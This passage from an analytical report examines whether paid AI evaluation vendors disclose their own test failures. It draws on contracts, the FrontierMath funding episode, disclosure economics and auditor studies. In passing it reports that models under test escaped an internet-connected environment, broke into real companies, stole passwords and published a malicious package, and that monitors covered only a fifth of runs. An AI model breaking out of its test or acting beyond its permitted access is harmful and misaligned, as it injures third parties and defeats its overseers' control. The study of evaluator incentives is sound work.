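Other security companies were also growing fast. The Belgian firm Aikido Security raised $370 million at a $4 billion valuation in December 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Belgium’s Aikido Security raises $370M at $4B valuation for AI cyber defence*). That was four times its value in January. If Irregular had also quadrupled in value, from $450 million to $1.8 billion, it would have been worth $300 million more than the reported price, so that price could be read as a loss.

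That figure is not a reliable estimate, because it depends on which company Irregular is compared with. Aikido is a single example and a different business. One could just as easily compare Irregular with Method Security, which uses AI to test defences as an attacker would, and conclude that Irregular did fine. Method raised $140 million at a $1.4 billion valuation in the same week as Aikido, with Thrive again among the lead investors (Stanciuc, 2026, *Method Security raises $140M at a $1.4B valuation*).

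A fairer comparison would need a group of similar vendors that had no failures, and there aren't enough of them. The available examples are also skewed towards success, because a security company that raises money at a high valuation makes the news, while one that lost its customers' trust and couldn't raise any probably wouldn't.

The incidents may also have enlarged the whole market, since more people presumably wanted to pay for testing after four developers' models had attacked real companies. Irregular could have lost some standing and market share and still gained business, if the market grew enough to make up for the lost share. In a slower market, with more competitors and customers cutting their budgets, the same failure might have put it out of business. The evidence from 2026 is therefore a poor guide to what vendors should expect in a downturn, and a slightly better guide to what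 they could have expected that summer, when there was plenty of work and few competitors. Fear of immediate ruin would have been a weak reason for Irregular to say so little, although its managers couldn't have known in August how things would turn out.

### Whether developers act on outside findings

The cost of a failure also depends on what customers are buying. A developer that relies on a vendor's results to decide whether a model is safe should care much more if those results are wrong than one that mainly wants to show it had the model tested.

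*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how developers respond to outside evaluations. The researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 separate findings. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might amount to a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. The researchers judged that 179 of the 211 met their criteria for significant risk, and for 154 of those (86%) they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. They documented some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

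The study counted a response only if the company publicly documented a specific remedy, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, and explicitly credited the finding. A developer that fixed the problem and said nothing would count as having ignored it. This could happen with Apollo's work on Codex auto-review. Apollo says that OpenAI is working with it on the weaknesses it found, but the case wouldn't meet the study's definition unless OpenAI published the changes and credited Apollo. The 86% is therefore best read as the share of serious findings for which an outsider can't tell whether the developer did anything.

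The sample probably also omits many of the findings most relevant to vendors, because the study used published reports and vendors often deliver their results privately to paying customers. Developers may well act more readily on work they commissioned than on an unsolicited academic paper.

Even so, the study is relevant to how much a measurement failure is likely to cost. If a developer never says publicly how it responded to a finding, outsiders have trouble telling whether a mistaken finding misled it. A vendor that discovers an error in an old result can then correct it privately with the customer, or leave it alone, with little risk that anyone else will notice. A break-in is harder to hide because it leaves traces on a third party's computer.

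## What contracts allow evaluators to say

An evaluator that wants to report a failure may have signed a contract that forbids it. This explanation for a vendor's silence overlaps with fear of lost sales, because vendors usually accept confidentiality clauses to win the work.

No contract between Irregular and any of its four affected customers is known to be public, so outsiders have to rely on developers' descriptions of their usual terms and on what evaluators have said about their own agreements.

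### The terms that matter after a failure

A non-disclosure agreement can cover everything an evaluator learns, including who hired it. METR did all its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under such agreements. In *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, METR said it had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found.

A client may also have the right to review a report before publication. OpenAI limits its review to confidentiality and factual accuracy, but this can still be broad. When a test goes wrong, the client's model is usually involved, so almost any useful account of the failure will contain something confidential.

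METR has since obtained better terms. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) helped it negotiate the agreements for its 2026 study of four developers' internal models. The companies could withhold non-public evidence but had no editorial control. METR first wrote a private report for each company, according to Backlist. METR also publishes summaries of its pre-release tests, as it did for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. These examples all concern findings about models. It is less clear how much METR may say about its own mistakes, though it showed several AI companies its account of the stolen key before publishing it.

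Control of the transcripts affects who can discover a failure. A transcript contains the developer's model output and the evaluator's test, so both parties have a reason to restrict it. Anthropic could search its own records for Irregular's fault, while OpenAI relied partly on Irregular's investigation. OpenAI has let METR and Apollo read its models' reasoning in evaluations since GPT-5, but it hasn't said publicly whether they may keep or publish what they read.

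A duty to notify would require the evaluator to report an incident to its client, ideally by a deadline. In August, OpenAI promised clearer notification processes, which suggests that its earlier arrangements were vague. No known published term requires an evaluation vendor to contact a victim.

Indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses, are the contract terms about which least is known. If a vendor has promised to pay for damage its tests cause, admitting fault could be expensive. Indemnities and liability insurance also often forbid the covered party from admitting fault without the payer's consent. It isn't public whether evaluation contracts include such terms. When Martin asked Irregular, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI whether any victims were considering legal action, none answered.

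Evaluators also restrict themselves. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of secrecy. At the strictest, only the researchers testing an unreleased model know which company made it, and they use a codename for the company, such as "playful-panda", even among themselves. Staff may comment on developers only from public information. METR also warns them not to confirm that they lack access to something, because a listener could then work out by elimination what they do have access to.

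METR logs and reviews slips and near-misses, but its policy does not commit it to publishing the log. METR also lets researchers see transcripts only from models they are authorised to work on. This protects clients, but a researcher looking for the same fault in several developers' models would need authorisation for all of them.

### The FrontierMath agreement

The best-documented confidentiality clause concerns a funder rather than a failed test. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model, which had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, compared with a previous best of 2%. Epoch did not publicly acknowledge OpenAI's support until then. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that more than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems,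 and that most had believed only Epoch would use them.

The following month *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticised the secrecy. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing who was paying and that OpenAI had access to much of the dataset. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder. By 21 January Fortune had covered the critics' complaints in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025).

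Epoch AI's contract with OpenAI explains only part of its silence about who funded FrontierMath. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Epoch needed permission to name OpenAI, asked for it before the November launch and received it before the o3 announcement. But the contract never prevented Epoch from telling the contributing mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and Epoch was at fault for telling only some of them.

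Besiroglu's reply was also too reassuring about how Epoch could check OpenAI's results. He wrote that Epoch had a separate set of problems OpenAI hadn't seen. Epoch's lead mathematician said on Reddit that Epoch was still developing that set. Epoch said in a statement that it was finalising 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. OpenAI's promise not to train models on FrontierMath was only verbal. Some commenters urged Epoch to get it in writing, though one contributor doubted this would help, because nobody could easily check whether OpenAI had kept its word.

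Epoch then promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. Epoch AI's *Our funding* now lists its work for AI companies, including two FrontierMath projects for OpenAI in 2026. It doesn't give the contracts' values and may omit those worth less than $30,000. Before accepting work, Epoch asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. None of these commitments specifically covers failed tests.

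Epoch publicly regretted the terms of its contract with OpenAI and still got more work from the company. This is mildly encouraging for a vendor worried about the consequences of candour, but OpenAI had already commissioned harder problems by the time Epoch published its clarification, and Epoch mostly blamed itself. The episode also gives a reason to ask for a clause's wording when an evaluator cites one, because Epoch's clause forbade less than Besiroglu's first explanation suggested.

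### Why both sides want secrecy

Some secrecy improves evaluations. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argued in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that developers and evaluators each need to protect information from the other, and that current arrangements mostly protect developers. They identified several such secrets, though not every evaluation involves all of them.

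| Who | What they keep secret | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | They are costly to produce, and a thief could misuse them |
| Developer | Architecture, training methods and how the model generates answers | Rivals could copy the improvements |
| Developer | Training data | It is expensive to assemble, may contain private material and could invite copyright claims |
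| Developer | Exact model version | It could give away design details, or show that the developer sells a different version from the one it submitted for testing |
| Developer | Versions without safeguards | Users could do harm with them and damage the developer's reputation |
| Developer | How the safeguards work | Attackers could get around them, and rivals could copy them |
| Evaluator | Test questions | A model could train on the answers, and some questions contain dangerous information |
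| Evaluator | Methods and scoring | A developer could improve the score without improving what it is meant to measure |

Bucknall and colleagues illustrated the last risk with Volkswagen's emissions scandal. Software in the cars recognised official tests from signs such as speed and steering wheel position, and changed how the emission controls worked. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when an evaluator is testing its model.

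Evaluators and developers conflict because each needs some of what the other is hiding. An evaluator needs to know which version of the model it is testing and may need a version without safeguards. It can also learn more if it sees the training data and the model's internal workings. The developer needs assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits and protecting the developer's secrets, and it can get this most easily by watching the test.

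Bucknall and colleagues define a mutual privacy problem as one where both sides need information the other wants to keep private. The evaluator requires something that the developer (the "model owner") wants to withhold, and the developer requires something that the evaluator wants to withhold.

Most evaluators reach the model through an interface that the developer runs, so the developer could record every question. Some developers offer not to keep the data, but an evaluator may have no way to verify this. Evaluators also have little bargaining power, because testing is voluntary and a developer that dislikes their terms can refuse to take part. Bucknall and colleagues added that a badly drafted legal requirement could shift the bargaining power to evaluators and put the developer's secrets at risk.

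The proposed fixes are at an early stage. Cryptography might one day prove that a developer isn't recording the questions, but the researchers knew of no work that had done this. Secure areas on computer chips could keep both sides' data private, though an early demonstration handled only benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. A neutral intermediary could see everything and tell each side only what it needs. This requires no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control.

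Bucknall and colleagues also considered whether developers should see how evaluators work. Anthropic said, after METR (then called ARC) tested one of its models, that it could have helped METR find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about METR's method. Bucknall and colleagues replied that developers could provide much of this help by giving evaluators more access and information. They also took seriously the case for public scrutiny of evaluators, and suggested that an accreditation body could check evaluators' quality without exposing their tests.

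The case for evaluator privacy is persuasive for test questions but weaker for faults in the test. If Irregular had been able to hide its tests from Anthropic, the open internet connection might have lasted longer. The intermediary looks like the best proposed fix here, since it could protect the questions and still notice a model attacking a real website.

The two-party model also leaves out the victim. One could add a third set, R_V, for what a victim needs to know, such as which of its passwords a model took. Any overlap between R_V and P_M or P_E would then create a further problem. Unlike the developer and the evaluator, the victim cannot negotiate beforehand.

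*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) reports that key AI companies have committed to letting outside evaluators see their operations. Deeper access will give evaluators more confidential information, so the terms governing what embedded evaluators may repeat will matter more.

### What the industry's guidance leaves out

OpenAI published its playbook for outside evaluations in May 2026, two months before the first of that summer's disclosures. OpenAI recommended that evaluators report what they were trying to show, which system they tested, how much computing effort they allowed, how they checked for errors, and which apparent successes they disqualified and why. An evaluator that followed this advice would be fairly open about possible measurement failures.

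OpenAI made these details "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns" and didn't say who decides whether a concern is justified. The playbook has no rules on who may publish, how evaluators should handle conflicts of interest, or what they should do after a containment or security failure. These omissions are understandable because it is mainly a guide to getting valid results.

In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum addressed confidentiality more directly, saying that assessors should receive only the information necessary, follow strict data-handling rules and keep to confidentiality agreements. Before receiving sensitive information, they should also show that they can protect it. The Forum did not say what assessors should do if they later fail to protect it.

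To address conflicts of interest, the Forum asked assessors for "independence of judgment" and asked those who repeat a developer's tests to be independent of the model's development. It set no rules on payment, investors or other work for the same client. It called for clear reporting of methods, results and limitations but didn't say whether assessors could publish without the developer's approval. It left funding models and ways of sharing findings to future work. The report has more detail on protecting developers' information than on protecting assessors' right to speak, which is unsurprising since the Forum's members are the developers who commission these tests.

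Government institutes have started from the opposite position. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommended that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default. According to AISI's summary, they should withhold sensitive details, such as cyber test data or ways to bypass safeguards, where publication could enable misuse or contaminate future tests. This advice concerns evaluation results, but if it were applied to failures, evaluators would have little reason to withhold how many occurred or when.

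### One fault and four rival clients

Suppose a vendor tests models for four competing developers, A, B, C and D. Client A discovers that the vendor's test environment was connected to the internet and that its own model broke into a real company. The vendor checks its logs and finds that the same thing happened with the other three clients' models.

Under a strict contract, everything the vendor learns while working for a client is confidential, including the client's identity. The vendor needs the client's written consent to tell anyone else, unless the law requires disclosure. A contract with an incident exception could instead set the limits and deadlines in the right-hand column. Both contracts are invented, and a real one might fall between them.

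| Who wants to know | Strict contract | Contract with an incident exception |
|---|---|---|
| Each client | What its own model did | Also the cause, the dates and what to look for in its logs, without other clients' names |
| Each victim | Nothing without the client's consent | Within 72 hours, which systems a model entered, when and how |
| The public | Nothing about any client that hasn't consented | After 30 days, the cause, dates and totals, without clients' names |

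Even under the strict contract, the vendor can probably warn B, C and D. A might claim the fault as its confidential information because A discovered it, but the vendor can confirm the fault independently by checking its own systems, then tell each client about that client's tests. It can't say that A's model published a malicious package, even though B would then know what to search for. Irregular notified OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic, so its terms either allowed such a warning or didn't deter it from giving one.

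Confidentiality can harm the victims of a model's break-in. The vendor may know which password a model stole, but only from a transcript that belongs to the client, so its contract may prevent it from warning the victim. This does little harm if the client warns the victim promptly, but if the client delays, the victim may go on using the stolen password. If two clients' models broke into the same website, its owner could receive two warnings that seem unrelated, even though the vendor knows that one fault caused both.

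Even an anonymous total can reveal a client's identity to the public. Suppose the vendor has six well-known clients, A to F, and announces that four were affected. At first, there are 15 possible combinations. Once A, B and C have come forward, the fourth must be D, E or F, and if E and F deny it, everyone knows it is D. Publishing the number of break-ins instead doesn't fully solve this, because a total higher than A, B and C have reported shows that another affected client hasn't come forward.

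The exception therefore can't guarantee D's anonymity, but it can give D time to disclose first. Irregular's customers went public 3, 8, 9 and 53 days after Anthropic notified Irregular. A 30-day deadline would have made the total public 23 days before the last customer went public. Irregular instead let its customers choose when to disclose.

Even a strict contract would let the vendor say that it can't comment on other clients. When Martin asked Irregular about this, it cited its continuing investigation, not a contract. That is only slight evidence against the contractual explanation, because mentioning a confidentiality clause might itself have hinted at a fourth customer. A commenter in the FrontierMath discussion suggested that Epoch answer questions about undisclosed funders with "yes", "no" or "can't reply". This would protect a client only if a vendor also said "can't reply" when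 it had nothing to hide.

The wording of an exception also matters. A vendor that *may* report an incident can still stay quiet for fear of offending D, while one that *must* report it can tell D it has no choice. But somebody has to enforce that duty. The clients could, though D may prefer not to, and victims usually can't enforce a contract they didn't sign unless it gives them that right.

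## Economic models of when a paid evaluator admits a failure

A vendor whose contract allows it to report a failure still has to decide whether to do so. The closest economic theory is about salesmen, company managers, auditors and credit rating agencies, who also know things their customers want to know. It mostly assumes that people calculate what they stand to gain and lose, and expect everyone else to do the same. Companies do that only roughly, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warned that an auditor's bias towards a paying client may be unconscious. But the theory helps identify which facts about a vendor's position would make it more likely to report a failure.

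### When silence is cheaper

Suppose a vendor has found a fault in one of its own tests and nobody else knows about it. Call the cost of self-disclosure D, which includes lost contracts, legal claims and embarrassment. If someone else exposes the fault, the vendor pays F instead, and the chance of that happening is q. Silence therefore costs qF on average, and it is the cheaper choice when

qF < D

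Disclosure can benefit the vendor only if F, the penalty when others discover a fault it hid, is larger than D, the penalty when it discloses the fault itself. The difference is the extra penalty for hiding the fault, which outsiders can impose only if they can tell that the vendor knew about it.

A vendor's clients are well placed to expose it, because they often hold records of what their own models did. Suppose there are n clients, and each has the same probability r of finding the fault and publishing it, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does is (1 − r)^n, so

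q = 1 − (1 − r)^n

In a purely illustrative case, D is $10 million, F is $25 million and r is 0.2. With one client, q is 0.2 and silence costs $5 million on average, half as much as disclosure. With four clients, q rises to about 0.59 and silence costs about $14.8 million on average, so the vendor saves nearly $5 million by disclosing. Disclosure becomes cheaper than silence once the vendor has three clients.

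Clients probably do not act independently. Anthropic started its search two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, and other developers presumably read the same news. Suppose that half the time some event prompts all four clients to look, each with a 40% chance of exposing the fault, and that otherwise nobody looks. Each client's average chance is still 20%, but q falls to about 0.44 and the cost of silence falls to $10.9 million, only slightly more than the cost of disclosure.

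Nobody knows the real value of r, but there are reasons to think it is low. *Deviant Machines* (2026) uses the criminologists' term "dark figure" for misconduct that never enters the record. It notes that OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the runs behind two reported cases. If a client monitored one run in five, noticed everything in those runs and always published what it found, its r would be 0.2 for a fault that appeared in a single run. Real clients also miss things they have looked for, as Anthropic did in July. But they have more chances to catch a fault that recurs in many runs, and victims can also expose faults, as Epoch did.

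### Clients who also prefer silence

A client that finds a fault may not publish it, particularly if its own model did the damage, and this lowers r in the formula. The table shows the average cost of silence, in millions of dollars, when every client that finds the fault publishes it and when only half do. The cost of disclosure is still $10 million.

| Number of clients | All publish (r = 0.2) | Half publish (r = 0.1) |
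|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 12.2 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 14.8 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 16.8 | 10.2 |

With four clients, silence now pays again. The vendor would need a fifth before disclosure became cheaper.

Clients who dislike publicity can also raise D, the vendor's cost of disclosure. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing that access. If annoying its clients added $5 million to D, the vendor would need nine clients instead of five before disclosing a failure was worthwhile, and there may not be nine developers to sell to.

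Companies seem to leave most reporting of AI incidents to others. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched 1,901 incidents to the securities disclosures of the companies involved, and found that the company itself had reported only 33 of them, or 1.7%. These companies provided or deployed AI systems, so the figure is weak evidence about testing firms. The data also cover only known incidents, so they can't show how often companies keep a failure secret by not reporting it.

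Irregular faced a more complicated choice than this. By the time it learned of the open internet connection on 27 July, Anthropic already knew and was about to publish, so the failure was almost certain to come out. Irregular could still decide how much to add, and each further fact had its own downsides and its own chance of coming out. For example, Anthropic could reveal what happened in its own tests, but it couldn't easily reveal a total across all of Irregular's customers.

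The chance of exposure also depends on the audience, because a client can often find the fault in its own logs and the public can't.

### Why silence might amount to a confession

So far, silence has harmed the vendor only if somebody exposes it, but customers may also draw conclusions from the silence itself. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in it and can be vague but can't lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller promises nothing, the buyer assumes that the box is empty.

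Economists use the term unravelling for a process in which each firm's disclosure gives the next-best firm a reason to disclose too. Suppose four AI evaluation vendors had zero, one, two and three serious incidents last year, and each can prove its number. If all of them keep quiet, customers assume an average of 1.5, so the vendor with none publishes its record. The average among the remaining three is now two, so the vendor with one incident publishes, and then the vendor with two does the same. Only the worst vendor stays silent, and customers can infer that it had three incidents.

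To make hiding information as attractive as he could, Grossman modeled a single seller who would never deal with the buyer again and had no reputation to protect. Even this seller couldn't mislead a rational buyer, so it gained nothing by withholding information. The result requires that disclosure is free, that buyers can check it afterwards, and that they know the seller has the information.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in a game between a salesman and a buyer. The salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one, but can't misreport it. The buyer assumes that anything missing is unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase.

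Milgrom was explicit that this requires the buyer to be able to verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." An evaluation vendor can hardly prove that. It could open its logs, but they contain its clients' secrets, and an outsider would still have to trust that no logs were missing. Newspaper readers can't check a claim like Irregular's published incident rate, though a buyer in Milgrom's game could.

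Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman picks the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst fact on the list. The salesman no longer discloses everything, even though nobody lies and the buyer is still suspicious. This version seems closer to how companies write short public statements about an accident.

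Grossman's partial solution for cases in which buyers can't check a seller's claims is a warranty against an event that both sides can observe later, such as a car breaking down. A seller who offers less than full cover reveals a lack of confidence in the car. An evaluation vendor could similarly promise to pay if a model broke out of its test. But Grossman assumed that the customer couldn't affect the chance of a breakdown. Anthropic, as the customer, probably did affect the chance of a breakout, because its prompt wrongly told Claude that there was no internet access. A vendor might therefore have good reasons to refuse a full warranty.

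### When outsiders can't tell what the vendor knows

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price but not the company's future earnings. He argued that investors don't know whether a manager has any information to release. Silence may mean bad news or no news, so investors can't punish it as harshly as the buyers in Grossman's model do. Managers with good news disclose it, while those with bad news stay silent, as do those with no information.

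Suppose, for example, that a company's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and that 75% of managers know their own company's value. In equilibrium, these managers disclose the value if it is above 33⅓ and keep quiet if it is below. A quarter of all companies are then silent because their managers don't know the value, and these companies are worth 50 on average. Another quarter are silent because their managers are hiding a low value, and these are worth 16⅔ on average. Investors can't tell the two groups apart, so they pay the average across both, 33⅓. The cutoff falls there because a manager whose company is worth exactly that much gets the same price by disclosing or keeping quiet.

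The cutoff is 100s/(1 + s), where s is the square root of the share of managers who are uninformed. It drops to 16⅔ when 96% of managers are informed. When all of them are, it drops to zero and everyone discloses, as in Grossman's model. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) developed the same idea and also found that investors' uncertainty leads to partial disclosure.

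This describes evaluators rather well, because they and developers do overlook failures, which makes ignorance a believable excuse. Irregular's open connection went unnoticed for months. According to *Deviant Machines*, Hugging Face's first automated scan after the July attack found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that it later recovered by copying the attacker's decoding method. Someone who heard nothing from an evaluator in June 2026 had no good reason to suspect a cover-up.

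Outsiders can weaken the excuse by finding out what the company knows. In Dye's later model, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, investors sometimes discover whether a firm has received information. The more likely they are to discover it, the less bad news the firm withholds. Similarly, after Anthropic's report of 30 July, everyone knew that Irregular knew about the fault, so saying nothing would have looked terrible. But outsiders still couldn't tell whether Irregular had found other affected customers, even after it answered on 7 August that the investigation was continuing.

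In Dye's model, ignorance is a matter of chance, whereas a vendor can choose how hard to look for faults. If a client finds a fault that the vendor never searched for, the vendor looks careless but can't be accused of a cover-up. When penalties are severe for concealment but mild for carelessness, some vendors may prefer to keep poor logs. Clients could discourage this by asking what a vendor searched, and how, before accepting its claim that it found nothing.

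Disclosure also has costs that don't depend on how bad the news is. One vendor may have a strict confidentiality clause and another a cautious lawyer, and outsiders can't see either. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) models costs that vary in this way and finds that full disclosure fails a standard stability test when an outcome with partial disclosure is possible. Roughly, full disclosure survives only if buyers assume the worst about any firm that stays silent. Once buyers accept that some firms stay silent because disclosure is costly, silence becomes less damaging and more firms choose it. This model fits an evaluation vendor better than Dye's original does, since admitting a failure can lead to lawsuits and lost contracts as well as change people's opinion of the company.

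### Auditors with many clients

A company pays the auditor who checks its accounts, which gives the auditor a reason to overlook problems. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, argued that large auditors are better able to resist this pressure. Her model assumes that an existing client is worth more to an auditor than a replacement would be, so a client that threatens to leave has some power. But if the auditor gives in and others find out, it may lose its other clients, so an auditor with more clients has more to lose.

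Suppose each client is worth $5 million to an auditor, and one of them threatens to leave unless the auditor ignores an error. If the auditor ignores it, there is a 30% chance that the truth comes out and every other client leaves. An auditor with four clients risks an expected loss of 0.3 × $15 million, or $4.5 million, to save $5 million, so it gives in. With five clients the expected loss is $6 million, so it refuses. With 20 clients the expected loss would be $28.5 million.

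DeAngelo's argument depends on clients being of similar size. An auditor that gets half its income from one company has much less to lose by pleasing it. A vendor with few frontier clients could easily be in that position. The argument also requires the other clients to care about the evaluator's honesty. An auditor's clients do, because investors won't trust accounts signed by a disgraced auditor. Developers may care less if they use outside tests mainly for their own information.

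The argument changes when the failure is the evaluator's own. DeAngelo's auditor keeps its other clients by being honest, and loses at most the one that made the threat. A vendor that admits to a faulty test may alarm all its clients at once. Having more clients therefore raises the vendor's potential loss from disclosure (D) as well as from exposure (F). If both grow in proportion to the number of clients, that growth cancels out in the condition qF < D. More clients would then encourage disclosure only because more of them might expose the fault.

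### Rating agencies and their reputations

Credit rating agencies assess how likely a borrower is to default, and usually charge the borrower for the assessment. They have long argued that reputation keeps them honest, since nobody would pay for ratings from an agency that investors no longer believed. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, tested this argument in a model where an agency issues ratings over a long period.

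"Rating the Raters" (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) shows that concern for its reputation keeps a credit rating agency honest only if the agency earns a large enough fraction of its income from something other than rating complex products, because it would lose that other income if it were caught inflating ratings. If complex products become its main business, the agency is sometimes too lenient, and once its reputation is good enough it inflates ratings every time. It can go through cycles in which it earns investors' trust by rating accurately and then exploits that trust by inflating ratings.

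Testing a frontier model is a complex product in this sense, because most outsiders can't check the result. A vendor that does little else would have the weakest reason to be honest. Apollo's sales of monitoring software should give it more reason, provided the buyers would leave if they learned that it had covered up a failure in its evaluations. If they only care whether the software works, those sales don't make honesty more likely. The economic model assumes a single agency with no competitors, which is too simple for evaluation, though not unreasonably so given how few vendors there are.

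*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2012) added competition and clients who shop around. In its model, a company selling an investment (the issuer) asks an agency for a rating. The agency receives an imperfect private signal about whether the investment is good or bad, then proposes a rating. The issuer pays only if it chooses to publish the rating. Some investors understand this conflict of interest, and others take ratings at face value.

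If a highly rated investment defaults, investors learn whether the agency lied, and they ignore a liar's future ratings. Like the vendor with one client, the agency therefore compares its fee with the expected damage to its reputation. Suppose its signal is right 80% of the time and bad investments default 25% of the time. An agency that hides a bad signal then gets caught 20% of the time. If its reputation is worth $25 million, the lie costs $5 million on average, and the agency will lie for any fee above that.

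Inflating ratings is more profitable when investors are trusting, because they will pay more for an investment with a good rating and the agency can charge the issuer more. Inflated ratings are therefore more likely in a boom, when investors are less careful and defaults are rarer. An agency is also more inclined to inflate ratings for an issuer that brings it a lot of business.

Competition can make matters worse even if every agency is honest. If an agency is right 80% of the time, an issuer with a bad investment has a 20% chance of getting a good rating from it by mistake. If the issuer can ask two such agencies and publish only the better rating, its chance rises to 36%, or 59% with four, assuming the agencies' mistakes are independent. In the model, one honest agency serves the market better than two honest ones. Two agencies do better only when a single agency would lie and two competing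 ones wouldn't, which can happen only if there are few trusting investors.

OpenAI's rule that payment never depends on the result removes the simplest incentive in this model to hide a failure. Shopping is harder to rule out, because a developer can usually choose which outside tests to commission and how to summarise the results. People who read only the system card are in much the same position as the model's trusting investors.

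Some economists have more faith in reputation. *Rating Agencies* presents a model in which reputation keeps ratings sound even though issuers pay for them, and it blames regulators' reliance on ratings more than the payment system. It accepts that some distortion remains because issuers needn't reveal the ratings they buy. By contrast, *Do Reputational Concerns Lead to Reliable Ratings?* finds that concern for reputation can itself distort ratings. A rating agency may ignore its private information to avoid looking wrong, and it tends to be too harsh when it has no competitors and too generous when it has some.

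### From false reports to the evaluator's own failures

In these models, auditors and rating agencies misreport something about the client, and the client wants them to. But a client rarely wants its evaluator's faulty equipment to stay faulty, so it has a reason to reward a vendor that privately admits a fault. The models' account of collusion therefore applies mainly to public disclosure of containment failures, which embarrasses the client as well as the vendor. Developers could then favour vendors that report problems to them quickly but don't disclose them to anyone else.

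Measurement failures should follow a different pattern. A developer will want a public correction if an error makes its model look more dangerous than it is. If the error makes the model look safer, the developer may be happy to leave it uncorrected, and few outsiders could find it. The economic models would therefore imply that vendors are more likely to correct errors that overstate a model's danger than errors that understate it. Vendors have published too few corrections to test this.

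*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* simulated what happens when evaluators depend on developers for revenue. When the simulated companies followed simple rules, the market became slightly more concentrated, though the change could easily have been chance. When language models made the decisions instead, the market became less concentrated, but there were only two such runs. The simulation measured concentration, which is at most indirectly related to whether an evaluator admits its mistakes.

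Concern for reputation also restrains an evaluator less when its own test has gone wrong. Investors notice a default because they lose money, and they can stop relying on a rating agency that misled them. If a test leads to a break-in, the victims may not notice, and they have no contract with the vendor to cancel. The vendor would lose little business over the harm unless its clients objected, the press took an interest or the law imposed a penalty.

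## Evidence from other industries where the inspected firm pays the inspector

Economists have tested some of these ideas in industries where companies pay for their own inspections. The best experiment took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors were mainly hiding their clients' failures, so American accounting firms and companies hit by cyberattacks are closer parallels to a vendor that hides its own failures.

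### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator can decertify an auditor that files false reports, and no audit firm may serve a plant for more than three years in a row. But the plant chooses and pays the auditor, and before the experiment the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable.

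*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that changed auditors' incentives. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants in two industrial regions to new rules, while the other 240 (the control group) kept hiring their own auditors.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so it couldn't shop for a lenient one. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per plant from a central fund. Control plants reported paying their auditors 24,000 rupees on average. Staff from independent engineering colleges also made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched these back-checks.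 The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some of the control plants. The plants' auditors had reported that 93% met the limit for airborne particles, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. The back-checks found only 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 56% of back-check readings met the legal standard, 29 percentage points lower than the auditors had reported.

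For plants under the new rules, that gap was only about five points, roughly 80% smaller. Some auditors were evidently still misreporting some results, since they put 39% of these plants in the band just below the particle limit, where the back-checks found 14%.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution readings were also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules than at the control plants. Nearly all of the difference came from cleaner wastewater, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The difference also depends partly on a few very dirty control plants. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

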